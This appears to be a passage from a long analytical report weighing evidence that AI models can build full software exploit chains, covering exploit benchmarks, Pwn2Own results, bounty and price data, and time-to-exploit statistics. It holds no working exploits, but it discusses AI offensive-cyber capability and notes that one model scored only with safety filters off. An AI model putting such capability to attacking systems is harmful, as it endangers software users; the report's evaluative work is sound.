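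*Has Mythos just broken the deal that kept the internet safe* describes Anthropic's chart of the results, which shows that 72.4% of attempts succeeded. That means the 181 exploits came from 250 attempts, five at each of 50 groups of crashes, so they can't be for 181 different bugs.

According to Carlini and colleagues, both models attacked a test harness that imitated the Firefox process for web content "without the browser's process sandbox or other defense-in-depth mitigations". The comparison is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview is far better at this stage of an exploit chain, but not that it can escape Firefox's sandbox.

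### Why one stage does not settle the chain

Mythos Preview's 21 out of 41 is about 51%. Suppose a browser chain needs two more stages, an escape from the process sandbox and an attack that gains root, and that the model succeeds at these 20% and 50% of the time. Both of those rates are invented. If the three stages are independent, the chance of completing the chain is

0.51 × 0.20 × 0.50 ≈ 0.05

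or about 5%. A model that passes the first stage half the time would then complete only one chain in twenty.

The 51% is also too high for a single run, since it counts a bug as solved if any of six attempts worked. Only 41 of Mythos Preview's 123 unaided runs reached tier 2, so a single run probably achieved code execution at most a third of the time. Using a third instead of 51% lowers the result to about 3%.

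Real stages are not independent, however. The rule that always holds is

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given both).

The second and third terms can differ greatly from the overall rates. With overall rates of 51%, 20% and 50%, the chance of completing the chain could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It would be 20% if the model passed both other stages on every target where it escaped the sandbox, and 0% if it failed at least one of them on each of those targets.

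The true figure may differ from 5% because the stages are probably not independent. It could be higher because a poorly maintained target is likely to be weak at several stages, and information about memory from the first stage may help in the next. It could be lower because the first exploit may leave the program too unstable for the second to run, or provide a capability that the second can't use, so the chain can fail even when each stage works well in its own test.

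An attacker can also try more than one bug. Suppose the model has ten possible sandbox escapes, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A low success rate per bug is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with enough bugs and enough money to try them would fail.

The tiers of *ExploitBench* show how to calculate such rates from real data. Working unaided, Mythos Preview reached tier 3 on 35 bugs, tier 2 on 21 and tier 1 on 18. If the model must reach tier 3 before tier 2, and tier 2 before tier 1, it escaped V8's sandbox on 60% of the bugs where it had gained control inside the sandbox, and ran code on 86% of those. The paper calls escaping the sandbox nearly certain for Mythos Preview, but it counts only the 21 bugs on which the model succeeded, and across all 35 this was the hardest step.

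### Memorised solutions, repeated attempts and saturation

Both academic benchmarks use public bugs, so a model may have seen a solution in training. The random checks in *ExploitBench* stop a model from copying exact values, and none of the 429 submissions that relied on fixed addresses earned credit for them. But a model can still remember the idea behind an exploit and rebuild the exploit from that, and Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled this out.

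One case suggests that memorization isn't the whole explanation. For an old V8 bug, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had discussed privately with the writer of an earlier exploit. The two had dismissed it as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about the technique. A more general way to address memorization is to use only recent bugs. Cheng and colleagues did this in a separate test on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), choosing 12 exploits that became public after every model's training data ended.

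Supplying the bug also makes the task much easier. In another internal test, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software and had it find the flaws itself. It gained full control of the program's flow on ten targets. This software differs from V8, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the benchmarks leave out finding the bug, which is a large part of an attacker's work.

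On *ExploitBench*, Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per unaided run and $299 per run with reminders. At those prices, six attempts at each of the 41 bugs cost about $62,000, or nearly $3,000 for each of the 21 successes. A government or a large company could easily afford that, but a score from six attempts shouldn't be compared with one from a single attempt.

Extra time helps some models much more than others. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. The two-hour score is therefore close to Opus 4.6's maximum under this setup, but it understates what Mythos Preview can do.

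A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Epoch AI found that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were saturated, which hid a large gap between the two models in exploit development. The Firefox test has little room left for higher scores, since Mythos Preview fell short of register control in only 16% of attempts. *ExploitGym* is harder to judge because nobody knows how many of its bugs are exploitable, so its real maximum could be well below 898.

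### Simulated network attacks

One of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks has 32 steps, but completing a step doesn't necessarily mean crossing a security boundary. *ExploitBench* distinguishes network attacks, which are about configuration and movement between machines, from its own tasks, which require the model to build exploit primitives. A model could complete many steps of a network attack by using stolen passwords and badly configured machines, without writing a new exploit.

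Completing all 32 steps is evidence that a model can sustain a long attack, which would help an attacker who already has a foothold. But Anthropic notes that its outside testers used simulated networks that lacked defensive tools real networks often have.

In the same outside testing, Mythos Preview couldn't complete a simulated network of industrial equipment and found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. The second failure is more relevant to full exploit chains than any completed network simulation, because the sandbox was a real boundary with its defences in place. It fits poorly with Anthropic's account of a four-bug browser chain from the same model, though the sandboxes may have been very different. Anthropic adds that performance kept improving up to the token limit, so the testers may have underestimated the model.

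### Scores in 2026

The table gives the scores published in April and May 2026. A dash marks a combination that those reports leave out.

| Model | *ExploitBench*: code execution, of 41 bugs | *ExploitGym*: supplied bug, of 898 | *ExploitGym*: any bug, of 898 | *ExploitGym*: solved again with defences on | Firefox 147: working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 18 unaided; 21 combined | 157 | 226 | 45 | 181 |
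| GPT-5.5 | 0 unaided; 2 with OpenAI's own scaffold | 120 | 210 | 21 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 54 | 65 | 3 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | – | 15 | 36 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 12 | 18 | 0 | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 | – |

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 placed Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, but "only modestly above" Mythos Preview. A small gain can mean the model has improved little, or that the test's remaining bugs are very hard or impossible to exploit.

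Scores also depend on which version of a model was tested. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but its safeguards pass cyber tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8, so its score reveals little about what the underlying model can do. GPT-5.5 made no progress on *ExploitGym* when Wang and colleagues turned on OpenAI's standard safety filters. The 120 successes in the table come from a version without the filters.

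In November, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) adopted *ExploitBench* to study long exploitation tasks. The paper separately reports the share of runs that reach tier 2 or higher, because publicly deployed models had struggled to get past tier 3. Epoch AI takes its figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard, where readers can look for scores newer than those in the table. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's supervised attack on a released browser is more direct evidence about whether the model can build a full chain than a score on any of these tests would be.

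### What a full-chain benchmark would need

In a benchmark for full chains, the model would have to start with control of only a web page, as an attacker does. The target would be an ordinary browser release on an up-to-date operating system, with every default defence on. The goal would be fixed in advance, such as reading a random secret from the user's files outside the browser, or from a file that only root can open. The exploit would have to get from the page to the secret in one run on a clean machine. *ExploitBench* lets a model demonstrate lower-tier capabilities in separate submissions, which is sensible for measuring progress but not enough to show that the model can build a full chain.

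One success on an old browser with known bugs would be enough to show that AI can build a full exploit chain. To show that it can do so autonomously, the model would also have to find the bugs itself in a current browser, and the testers would need to confirm that none of them was already public.

Measuring reliability would require many targets, because a small test could easily miss a real ability. If a model failed on all 20 targets in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. That is well above the 5% in the invented example, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

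## Reading hacking contests, bug bounties and exploit prices

The Pwn2Own contest already meets several requirements for a full-chain benchmark. Entrants attack current products with the default defences on, and the organisers decide what counts as success. A win is therefore strong evidence that an exploit works, but weak evidence about who or what built it, because the organisers test only the finished exploit.

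### How Pwn2Own tests an entry

Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules for the Berlin contest in May 2026, contestants signed up for each target in advance and learned its exact version and configuration when they registered. The targets ran the latest, fully patched operating systems. Contestants had to attend in person and had three attempts of ten minutes each, all within half an hour. They could repair the exploit between attempts.

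Once a Pwn2Own attempt starts, the exploit has to run by itself. For example, the rules don't allow a contestant to copy a password from the output of the first stage and paste it into the second. Pwn2Own therefore tests whether the stages of a chain work together, which *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* don't test.

An entry must also get past the target's defences, including a full escape from any sandbox, unless the category's rules differ. The browser category also accepts attacks on the renderer alone. In Berlin, such an attack on Chrome was worth $75,000, and one that also escaped the sandbox was worth $175,000. For Firefox, the prizes were $50,000 and $100,000. A headline about a team that "hacked Chrome" could refer to either kind of entry. On Windows, the attacker's code should end up with at least the privileges of an ordinary user, which are enough to run commands as that user but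 not to control the whole machine.

Contest entries must use bugs that are new to both the vendor and the organisers. A collision is an entry that works but uses a bug already known to the vendor or shown by someone else, and it usually earns a smaller prize. It is still good evidence that the exploit works, but weaker evidence that the entrant can find new bugs.

Winners hand over the working exploit and a white paper that explains every bug and the order in which the exploit uses them. The Zero Day Initiative passes these to the vendor, which has 90 days to release a fix before the technical details become public. Few of the AI developers' own demonstrations have had this much outside checking.

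### What contestants have to disclose about AI

Neither the Berlin rules nor the Zero Day Initiative's rules for the October contest in Ireland require contestants to disclose their use of AI. The organisers may ask about it in the registration questionnaire, which both sets of rules mention but don't reproduce. The closest published requirement is that the white paper include comments on the code written by the contestant.

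Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) is an account by a researcher who attended some of the sessions in which winners explained their bugs, and who asked teams in person about their use of AI. All the contestants he met had used a language model. Nearly all had used one for the white paper, and teams who didn't speak English found it useful for translation. Many had used a coding agent to look for bugs, with a high rate of false positives. Some had used AI mainly to develop the exploit, especially to hide the attack from security software. No one reported using Mythos.

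The article's summary says every team used a language model, which is a broader claim than the sessions its author attended can support. A second report from Trend Micro says most contestants used AI agents and a small number used no AI. "Used AI" can mean anything from translating a document to writing part of the exploit.

### Berlin, May 2026

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants won $1,298,250 for 47 unique zero-days. Dustin Childs is the Zero Day Initiative's head of threat awareness and writes its contest reports.

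Two of the biggest prizes went to Orange Tsai of the Taiwanese team DEVCORE. He earned $175,000 for combining four bugs to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser, and $200,000 for combining three to take over a Microsoft Exchange mail server. Trend Micro reports that the Edge attack only required the victim to load a page, and that none of its four bugs was catastrophic alone. All four were errors in the browser's logic, not memory corruption. *ExploitBench* is built around memory corruption in V8, so a model could do badly on it and still be useful for a chain like this one. The Exchange attack started from a machine with few privileges inside the organisation's network, much closer to the target than a web page.

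The number of bugs an attack uses is a poor guide to how much it achieves. TrendAI (2026), Trend Micro's business-security arm, credits a member of STARLabs SG with using one memory corruption bug to escape a virtual machine on VMware ESXi and run code in another customer's machine on the same host. The attack also earned $200,000.

Several experienced teams failed on stage. Childs lists seven entries from the first two days that teams could not get working in time, including attacks on Safari, Firefox, SharePoint and Red Hat Linux. The Safari and Firefox entries covered only the renderer. OpenNET's *На соревновании Pwn2Own в Берлине продемонстрированы взломы RHEL, Windows 11 и AI-агентов* (2026) adds a failed attempt on ESXi, and Edge is the only browser in its list of awards.

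An exploit that fails on stage may have worked before, since exploits can be unreliable and thirty minutes is a short time to repair one. A live test is still better evidence than a developer's announcement, which can leave out failed attempts.

### What the organisers said about AI and the surge

Pwn2Own Berlin was the first Pwn2Own to receive more entries than it could accept. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reports that the Zero Day Initiative received close to 100 entries in the last 72 hours of registration and turned away researchers who had working exploits. Submissions to its year-round bug-buying programme had risen 450% in a year.

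Childs told the outlet that the extra contest entries were "the direct result of researchers using AI tools" to find bugs and write the registration documents. He is well placed to know, since his organisation sees the entries. But he did not say that AI had written the exploits, or how many entrants had used AI. In *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, Childs (2026) attributed the stricter entry rules that followed to the number of registrations and late entries, without mentioning AI.

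The 450% figure also counts submissions before anyone has checked them. Childs said that the Zero Day Initiative was using AI agents to filter out poor submissions, so an analyst looked at 20 cases instead of 1,000. If that ratio is typical, valid submissions could have risen by much less than 450%, or even fallen. He also argued that skilled researchers were still finding bugs that AI code reviews had missed.

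Part of the rise reflects an industry-wide increase in reported bugs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) cites a Google count in which vulnerability disclosures across the industry doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July. That increase alone would have brought more bugs to the contest.

### The Firefox chain that never reached the stage

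One researcher the organisers turned away, known as ggwhyp, had hoped to enter a full exploit chain against Firefox on Windows. According to Security Point Break, ggwhyp instead reported the bugs to Mozilla, which fixed them in Firefox 150.0.3, released the week of the contest. Childs confirmed that the fix "ended up knocking out other Firefox entries" that the organisers had accepted.

He did not say which ones. On the first day, Childs recorded that two Firefox entries had been withdrawn but gave no reason. A third failed on stage the next day. All three targeted only the renderer, so the results don't include the most ambitious Firefox attack that anyone is known to have prepared for Berlin.

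Berlin's results make Firefox look harder to attack than it was a few weeks earlier. No one won a prize for hacking it, but at least one researcher apparently had a full chain, and several other entries seem to have depended on the same bug. A vendor that fixes hundreds of bugs a month, as Mozilla did in April, can also accidentally fix the ones that entries rely on. If AI helps vendors find and fix bugs faster, fewer browsers may be hacked at contests even while AI makes attackers more capable.

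The chain is weaker evidence than a win on stage would have been. Mozilla confirmed the vulnerabilities and was aware of demonstration videos, but said it knew of no release of the exploit code. Security Point Break does not report whether ggwhyp used AI.

### Ireland, October 2026

The organisers changed the entry rules before the next contest, held in Cork from 6 to 8 October. Contestants needed to have earned at least $15,000 in total from the Zero Day Initiative, though up to ten newcomers could also enter. The organisers capped entries at 80 overall and five per contestant.

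These rules make it hard to tell whether the surge continued. They also exclude many of the people whose results would be most interesting, since an inexperienced person who could build a full exploit chain with AI probably wouldn't have earned $15,000 in bounties.

Even so, the contest produced more than the year before. Heute's *Hacker knacken Handys und kassieren 1,2 Millionen* reports 98 zero-days and $1,262,000 in prize money. Dotekomanie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026) reports that 51 of 63 attempts succeeded, including three of four against Google's Pixel 10 phone and all seven against Samsung's Galaxy S26.

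The Pixel results are the closest to a full exploit chain on a current phone. The Japanese company Ikotas Labs won $300,000 for combining several bugs. Two other teams succeeded, one with a chain of two bugs, according to KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own*. The rules required each team to escape any sandbox and either run code on the phone or retrieve information that an app normally can't reach. They did not require control of the whole phone. An attack could start over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi instead of from a web page and still count as "remote".

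Ikotas's attack on the Samsung phone may not have given full control, although Cybernews' *Hackers crack Samsung Galaxy S26 with single email in zero-day attack* (2026) describes it as a complete hijack. Ikotas's chief executive, Satoki Tsuji, had described a separate chain for gaining more privileges after the first attack.

Cybernews's figures also show how collisions inflate the apparent number of discoveries. The first three successful attacks on the Galaxy S26 used four bugs each, but only five of the twelve were new. Teams that use the same AI models might find the same bugs, so a rise in collisions could be a sign of AI use. It could equally mean that many people had studied the same part of a popular phone.

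None of these accounts describes what AI contributed to the winning chains. The closest is Tsuji's post before the Berlin contest that AI was causing the mass discovery of zero-days, which was about the field rather than his own entries. Zero Day Initiative posts up to 18 November report no later contest, and the organisers plan the next one for early 2027. The 90-day period for the Irish bugs ends around 6 January 2027, after which technical details of the phone chains may start to appear. Those details could show which boundaries each chain crossed, but not what AI contributed unless the winners choose to describe it.

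### Programmes that pay all year

Google pays for working exploits through two standing programmes, v8CTF for the V8 engine and kernelCTF for the Linux kernel. In both, the researcher attacks a copy that Google runs and proves success by retrieving a flag. A count of captured flags is much better evidence than a count of bug reports, because every flag required a working exploit.

Like *ExploitGym*, the two programmes test separate links of a chain, not whether a researcher can join them. A jump in valid entries would suggest that one link had become easier to build, although the payment rules can hide such a jump. If a programme pays only for the first valid exploit against each release, faster researchers will win sooner, but the number of winners will barely change.

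Ordinary vendor bounties mostly reward individual bugs, and many don't require a complete exploit. They also pay the person who sends the report, whether a human or an AI did the work. Google paid for the bugs in Calif's Chrome chain, but people know how Calif divided the work between humans and AI only because Calif wrote about it.

### What prices can and can't show

If AI made full exploit chains much cheaper to build, more people would offer them and their price should eventually fall. Pwn2Own is a natural place to look for a fall because it publishes its prizes. The largest fall so far shows how misleading a price can be.

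*Pwn2Own Returns to Ireland with a One Million Dollar WhatsApp Target* (Childs, 2025) announced a top prize of $1 million for an attack on the messaging service WhatsApp. In 2026 the top prize was $300,000, a fall of 70%. A loss of funding from Meta, which owns WhatsApp, is a more likely explanation than a new supply of exploits, because nobody had demonstrated a working WhatsApp exploit in 2025. Meta was a partner in the 2025 contest, and the Zero Day Initiative's rules that year barred Meta employees from entering. The 2026 rules no longer mention Meta, which suggests that it had stopped contributing, although the organisers have not explained the cut.

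The average payment per bug has also fallen. The table combines the 2026 totals with the 2025 totals for Berlin, from Security Point Break, and Ireland, from *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025).

| Contest | Unique zero-days | Total paid | Average per zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin 2025 | 29 | $1,078,750 | $37,200 |
| Berlin 2026 | 47 | $1,298,250 | $27,600 |
| Ireland 2025 | 73 | $1,024,750 | $14,000 |
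| Ireland 2026 | 98 | $1,262,000 | $12,900 |

The average fell by about a quarter in Berlin and by 8% in Ireland. The organisers set the prizes in advance and the mix of targets changes every year, so a lower average doesn't mean that exploit prices fell. Many of Berlin's 2026 targets were AI tools with prizes of $20,000 to $40,000.

Later winners also receive less for the same target. In Berlin, the first team to gain higher privileges on Windows 11 won $30,000, while the fourth won $7,500. In Ireland, the three successful attacks on the Pixel 10 earned $300,000, $150,000 and $112,500. A random draw decides the order, so a smaller payment may only mean that a team drew a later slot.

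Prices outside contests are harder to interpret. Brokers buy exploits and resell them, often to governments, and some publish the most they will pay for a full chain on a phone or browser. The actual sales are secret, and a broker can advertise a high price without ever paying it. A broker might also cut its prices because a government customer has a smaller budget or already owns enough exploits.

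Better defences raise exploit prices, which can offset a fall caused by AI. If a chain that once needed two bugs now needs four, its price may stay the same even though AI has halved the work on each bug. A steady price is therefore weak evidence that AI has made no difference.

| Change | How AI could cause it | What else could cause it | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a full chain falls | Chains take less work to build | Smaller budgets; a sponsor leaves; buyers lose interest in the product | Whether sellers offer more valid chains at the lower price |
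| Valid submissions jump | More people can build working exploits | More researchers; higher prizes; new or weaker targets; looser rules | A count for the same target under the same rules |
| Fewer browsers fall at contests | Vendors use AI to fix bugs first | Stronger defences; stricter entry rules; entrants prefer easier targets | Withdrawals, and fixes released just before the contest |
| Collisions become more common | Teams use the same models and find the same bugs | Many people study the same popular component | Each team's account of how it found its bugs |

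Price and quantity are much more informative together than separately. If the price of a Chrome chain fell while the number of valid Chrome chains rose, and the rules and defences stayed the same, chains would probably have become cheaper to build. AI would be a plausible cause, but having more trained researchers would have the same effect.

Another possible sign is the gap between the prizes for a Chrome renderer attack with and without a sandbox escape, which was $100,000 in Berlin. If the organisers reduced that gap over several contests while leaving the renderer prize alone, this would suggest that escapes had become easier to obtain. A change in one year would not be enough, since the organisers can have many reasons for adjusting a prize.

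### The contest result that would tell the most

The most informative result would be a win against a current browser or phone by a team that declared in advance that AI had built its entry and published complete logs afterwards. Pwn2Own's existing rules would cover the target, the defences and the live test, but the team would have to supply the evidence of whether AI or people did the work.

Before the work begins, a team should declare its targets, its model, its scaffold and what its human members will be allowed to do. The Zero Day Initiative announced the targets for the Irish contest on 21 July, 77 days in advance, so a team could have made this declaration that day. It could then have published a hash of its logs when it registered and released the full logs, including every failed run and human message, after the vendor's fix.

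A win under these conditions, with a goal outside the sandbox, would show that AI can build a full exploit chain. If the logs also showed that people had done none of the exploit work, the win would be strong evidence of autonomy, more convincing than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published. A win that compromised only the renderer would not support either conclusion.

It would still be weak evidence of reliability. A contestant in Ireland could enter at most five targets. Even if one team's AI won on all five, its true success rate could be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level. This assumes the team committed to those five before starting. If it tried thirty targets and registered only the five that worked, the wins would show much less.

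A declared entry that failed would also be useful if the team published its logs, because they would show which boundary stopped the model. The organisers could get part of this information by asking every winner to state in the white paper which steps an AI model carried out and how people helped it.

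## Reading the time from disclosure to exploitation

The fall in time to exploit since 2018 is weak evidence that AI can build full exploit chains. Many people use this measure as evidence about attackers, because contests and bounties show what researchers can build. Published averages have fallen from months to below zero, and Tom's Hardware presents the fall as an effect of AI. But it has several other causes, and most of the attacks behind it probably needed only one bug.

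### One formula, several choices

For a single vulnerability, the formula is

time to exploit = date of first exploitation − start date

and the result is negative if exploitation came first. The start date can be the release of the patch, the publication of the flaw's CVE record or the first public mention of the flaw anywhere. The end date is harder to establish, because attackers don't announce when they begin. Publishers often use the day someone reported an attack, the day a catalogue listed the flaw or the day exploit code became public. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, uses both public exploit code and a catalogue listing.

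Suppose attackers start using a flaw on 1 March. The vendor releases a patch on 10 March, the CVE record appears on 12 March, a researcher publishes exploit code on 20 March and a government catalogue lists the flaw on 25 March.

| Start | End | Time to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | First attack | −9 days |
| CVE record | First attack | −11 days |
| CVE record | Public exploit code | +8 days |
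| CVE record | Catalogue listing | +13 days |

The attackers did the same thing in every row, but the flaw counts as a zero-day in two rows, while defenders appear to have had a week or more in two others.

The choice between mean and median also matters, because a few flaws that attackers first exploit years after disclosure can pull the mean far above the median. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier study in which exploit code took a median of 2 days and a mean of 91 days to become public.

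### The US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities

Many published figures rely on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) opened in November 2021. It lists flaws that CISA has confirmed attackers are using. According to *KEVGraph* (2026), a paper on deciding which flaws to fix first, each entry gives the CVE number, the product, a short description, the date CISA added the flaw and a deadline for federal agencies to deal with it.

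Entries in CISA's catalogue don't give the date of first exploitation, an omission Jericho (2026) criticises in *Zero Day Clock*. CISA usually adds a flaw after the first public evidence that it has been exploited. Garrity reports in *2025 Q1 Trends in Vulnerability Exploitation* that CISA added 73 flaws in the first quarter of 2025, 61 of which already had public evidence of exploitation. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which has its own catalogue. In March 2026, Jericho counted 1,536 flaws in CISA's catalogue, 4,621 in VulnCheck's and 6,810 in VulnDB, the commercial database that Jericho works on.

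Bonhomme and Dulaunoy checked what the dates in catalogues and similar sources refer to. They had an exploitation date for 3,756 flaws, but for 2,401 of them it was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. First-hand observation supplied 875 dates, nearly all from decoy computers that record attacks on themselves. 1,041 dates fell on days when someone had added or imported a large backlog, so exploitation had already begun, often years earlier.

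Their first attempt shows how easily such data can mislead. One of their tools recorded the publication of exploit code as exploitation, which made 40% of the exploitation dates wrong. Correcting this cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

### How the main series are made

Google's series comes from Mandiant, its incident-response business, and measures the mean number of days from patch to exploitation, including exploitation before the patch. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds −1 for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025, but assigns the 63 days to 2018 alone.

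Google doesn't attribute this fall to AI. In *M-Trends 2026*, the company's summary of its 2025 investigations, Kutscher writes that Google does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The averages are also less precise than they look. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note that, for the 2023 study, Google's analysts often had no date of first exploitation or knew it only to the month or quarter.

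The security company Rapid7 measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025, but it would also fall if CISA listed flaws faster and attackers were no faster. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) quotes Rapid7's mean for high and critical flaws, which fell from 61.0 days to 28.5. A report using Rapid7's data could therefore give the time as either five days or about four weeks.

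The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, measures the time from a flaw's publication in the National Vulnerability Database to its earliest date in CISA's or VulnCheck's catalogue. For older flaws without a good catalogue date, it can use the date exploit code was published. Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* gives a median of 771 days for 2018, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025. An earlier version of the method also counted demonstration code on GitHub as an exploit for newer flaws, so older copies of the chart may not be comparable.

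Some of the claims on Zero Day Clock go further than the site's data. For example, *The Collapse* states that attackers exploited most of the flaws in the 2025 group before disclosure, but the underlying figure of 54% includes flaws exploited on the day of disclosure.

Jericho also doubts the Clock's count of 320 zero-days for 2024, compared with VulnDB's 89. The Clock starts with the CVE record, which can appear long after a flaw becomes public. If attackers exploit the flaw in between, the Clock counts an n-day as a zero-day. The objection is sound, though Jericho works on a competing product.

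Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck's median time from CVE publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Although the Clock uses VulnCheck's catalogue, its 2025 median is zero days. Most of the difference probably comes from how they assign flaws to years. VulnCheck uses the year in which evidence of exploitation first appeared, while the Clock uses the year in the CVE number. If attackers first exploit a 2019 flaw in 2025, it adds a delay of about six years to VulnCheck's 2025 sample but is not in the Clock's 2025 group.

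| Series | Start | End | Average | How flaws enter a year | Result in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Patch | First known exploitation | Mean | Year of disclosure, in the 2023 study | 63 (2018), −1 (2024), about −7 (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | Median | Year of disclosure | 8.5, then 5.0 (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Database publication date | Earliest catalogue date | Median | Year in the CVE number | 771 (2018), 0.5 (2024), 0 (2025) |
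| VulnCheck | CVE publication | First evidence of exploitation | Median | Year the evidence appeared | 120 (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |

### Why recent years look faster

Grouping flaws by the year in their CVE number makes exploitation in recent years look faster than it is. The Clock's published table comes from an audit on 11 May 2026, when a flaw disclosed on 1 January 2025 had been public for 495 days. If that flaw took attackers 771 days to exploit, the median for 2018, it couldn't yet be in the data. The 2025 group therefore contains only flaws that attackers exploited fairly quickly, and its average is likely to rise as slower cases are added. The 2026 group contained only 44 flaws, and there had been even less time for slow cases to appear.

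Counting exploitation within a fixed period, such as a month, solves this problem if every flaw has been public for at least that long. VulnCheck's counts by this method have barely changed. The Next Web reports that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in VulnCheck's 2026 data, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, apparently over the same half of each year. Published vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Rapid7 reports that the second quarter of 2026 had twice as many new high and critical flaws as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited ones held roughly steady at 40.

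### The origin of "28.3% within 24 hours"

This figure comes from Garrity's report on the first quarter of 2025. VulnCheck found 159 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first became public in that quarter. For 45 of them, or 28.3%, the evidence appeared before the CVE record or less than a day after it. The count of 45 comes from The Hacker News (2025).

The 28.3% figure covers only the 159 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, and leaves out the far larger number with no known exploitation. The Zero Day Clock estimates that attackers exploit about 1.5% of all published flaws. If they exploit 28.3% of those within a day, that is roughly 0.4% of all published flaws.

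Secondary accounts often omit or misstate both the denominator and the source of VulnCheck's figure. CyberScoop's *VulnCheck spotted 159 actively exploited vulnerabilities in first few months of 2025* opens by saying that attackers exploited nearly a third of vulnerabilities within a day, but soon gives the total of 159 exploited vulnerabilities. Claw Times credits the figure to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, applies it to CVEs in general and names frontier AI models as a primary driver. Kutscher's summary of *M-Trends 2026* does not include the percentage. *The Collapse* correctly credits VulnCheck.

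The figure also includes zero-days, so it doesn't measure how quickly attackers can turn a disclosure into an exploit. It has stopped rising. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* puts the share exploited on or before the day of the CVE record at 32.1% for the first half of 2025. The share was about 29% for all of 2025 and 23.4% for the first half of 2026, even though VulnCheck's median time to exploitation fell over the same period.

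Some of the rise to 32.1% came from changes in reporting. VulnCheck originally reported 23.6% for 2024, but later evidence increased that figure. In June 2025, the company also issued at least 32 CVE records for flaws that already had evidence of exploitation. Those flaws appear to have been exploited very quickly only because their records were late.

### How the average can fall when attackers are no faster

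Suppose attackers exploit ten bugs in each of two years. In the first year, they exploit two bugs 20 days before the patch and eight bugs 10 days after it. In the second year, they exploit five bugs at each of those times.

Year one: (2 × −20 + 8 × 10) ÷ 10 = +4 days

Year two: (5 × −20 + 5 × 10) ÷ 10 = −5 days

The mean time from disclosure to exploitation has turned negative, but attackers still take 10 days to exploit a bug once the patch is out, so exploitation of known bugs hasn't sped up. The median doesn't show this either, since it falls from +10 to −5 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoid the problem by reporting negative and positive intervals separately.

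Information Security Buzz reports that the mix in Google's data has shifted in this direction, with zero-days rising from 62% of the exploited flaws in 2021–22 to 70% in 2023. But that is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 32 days to 5. If the average for each type had stayed the same, the two averages would have to be about 340 days apart for an eight-point shift to lower the overall mean by 27 days (27 ÷ 0.08). Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers were also exploiting n-days sooner, so some of the fall was probably real.

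A change in the mix could much more easily produce the later fall, from −1 to −7. If the two averages were 75 days apart, another eight-point shift would be enough. Google could settle this by publishing a separate average for n-days each year.

### Other causes of a falling figure

Better detection makes the recorded date of exploitation earlier. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compares exploited flaws in the products of Chinese firms and of 13 large American organisations. The median delay between publication and the first evidence of exploitation was 175 days for the Chinese products and zero for the American ones. Mosk attributes the difference to later detection of attacks on the Chinese products. If detection improved, the measured time to exploit for those products could fall by months even if attackers did nothing differently. Google's analysts also suggested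 better detection as a possible reason for the rise in zero-days in 2023.

More reporting has a similar effect. Jericho points out that almost nobody systematically tracked exploited vulnerabilities in 2018, when the Clock's series begins. Researchers had to reconstruct many of the early cases later, whereas several organisations now record new ones within days.

Public proof-of-concept code, which a person or an AI model may have written, can save attackers work. But Google's analysts found no consistent relationship between the release of an exploit and the start of attacks in 2023, and 72% of the flaws with public exploit code had no known exploitation.

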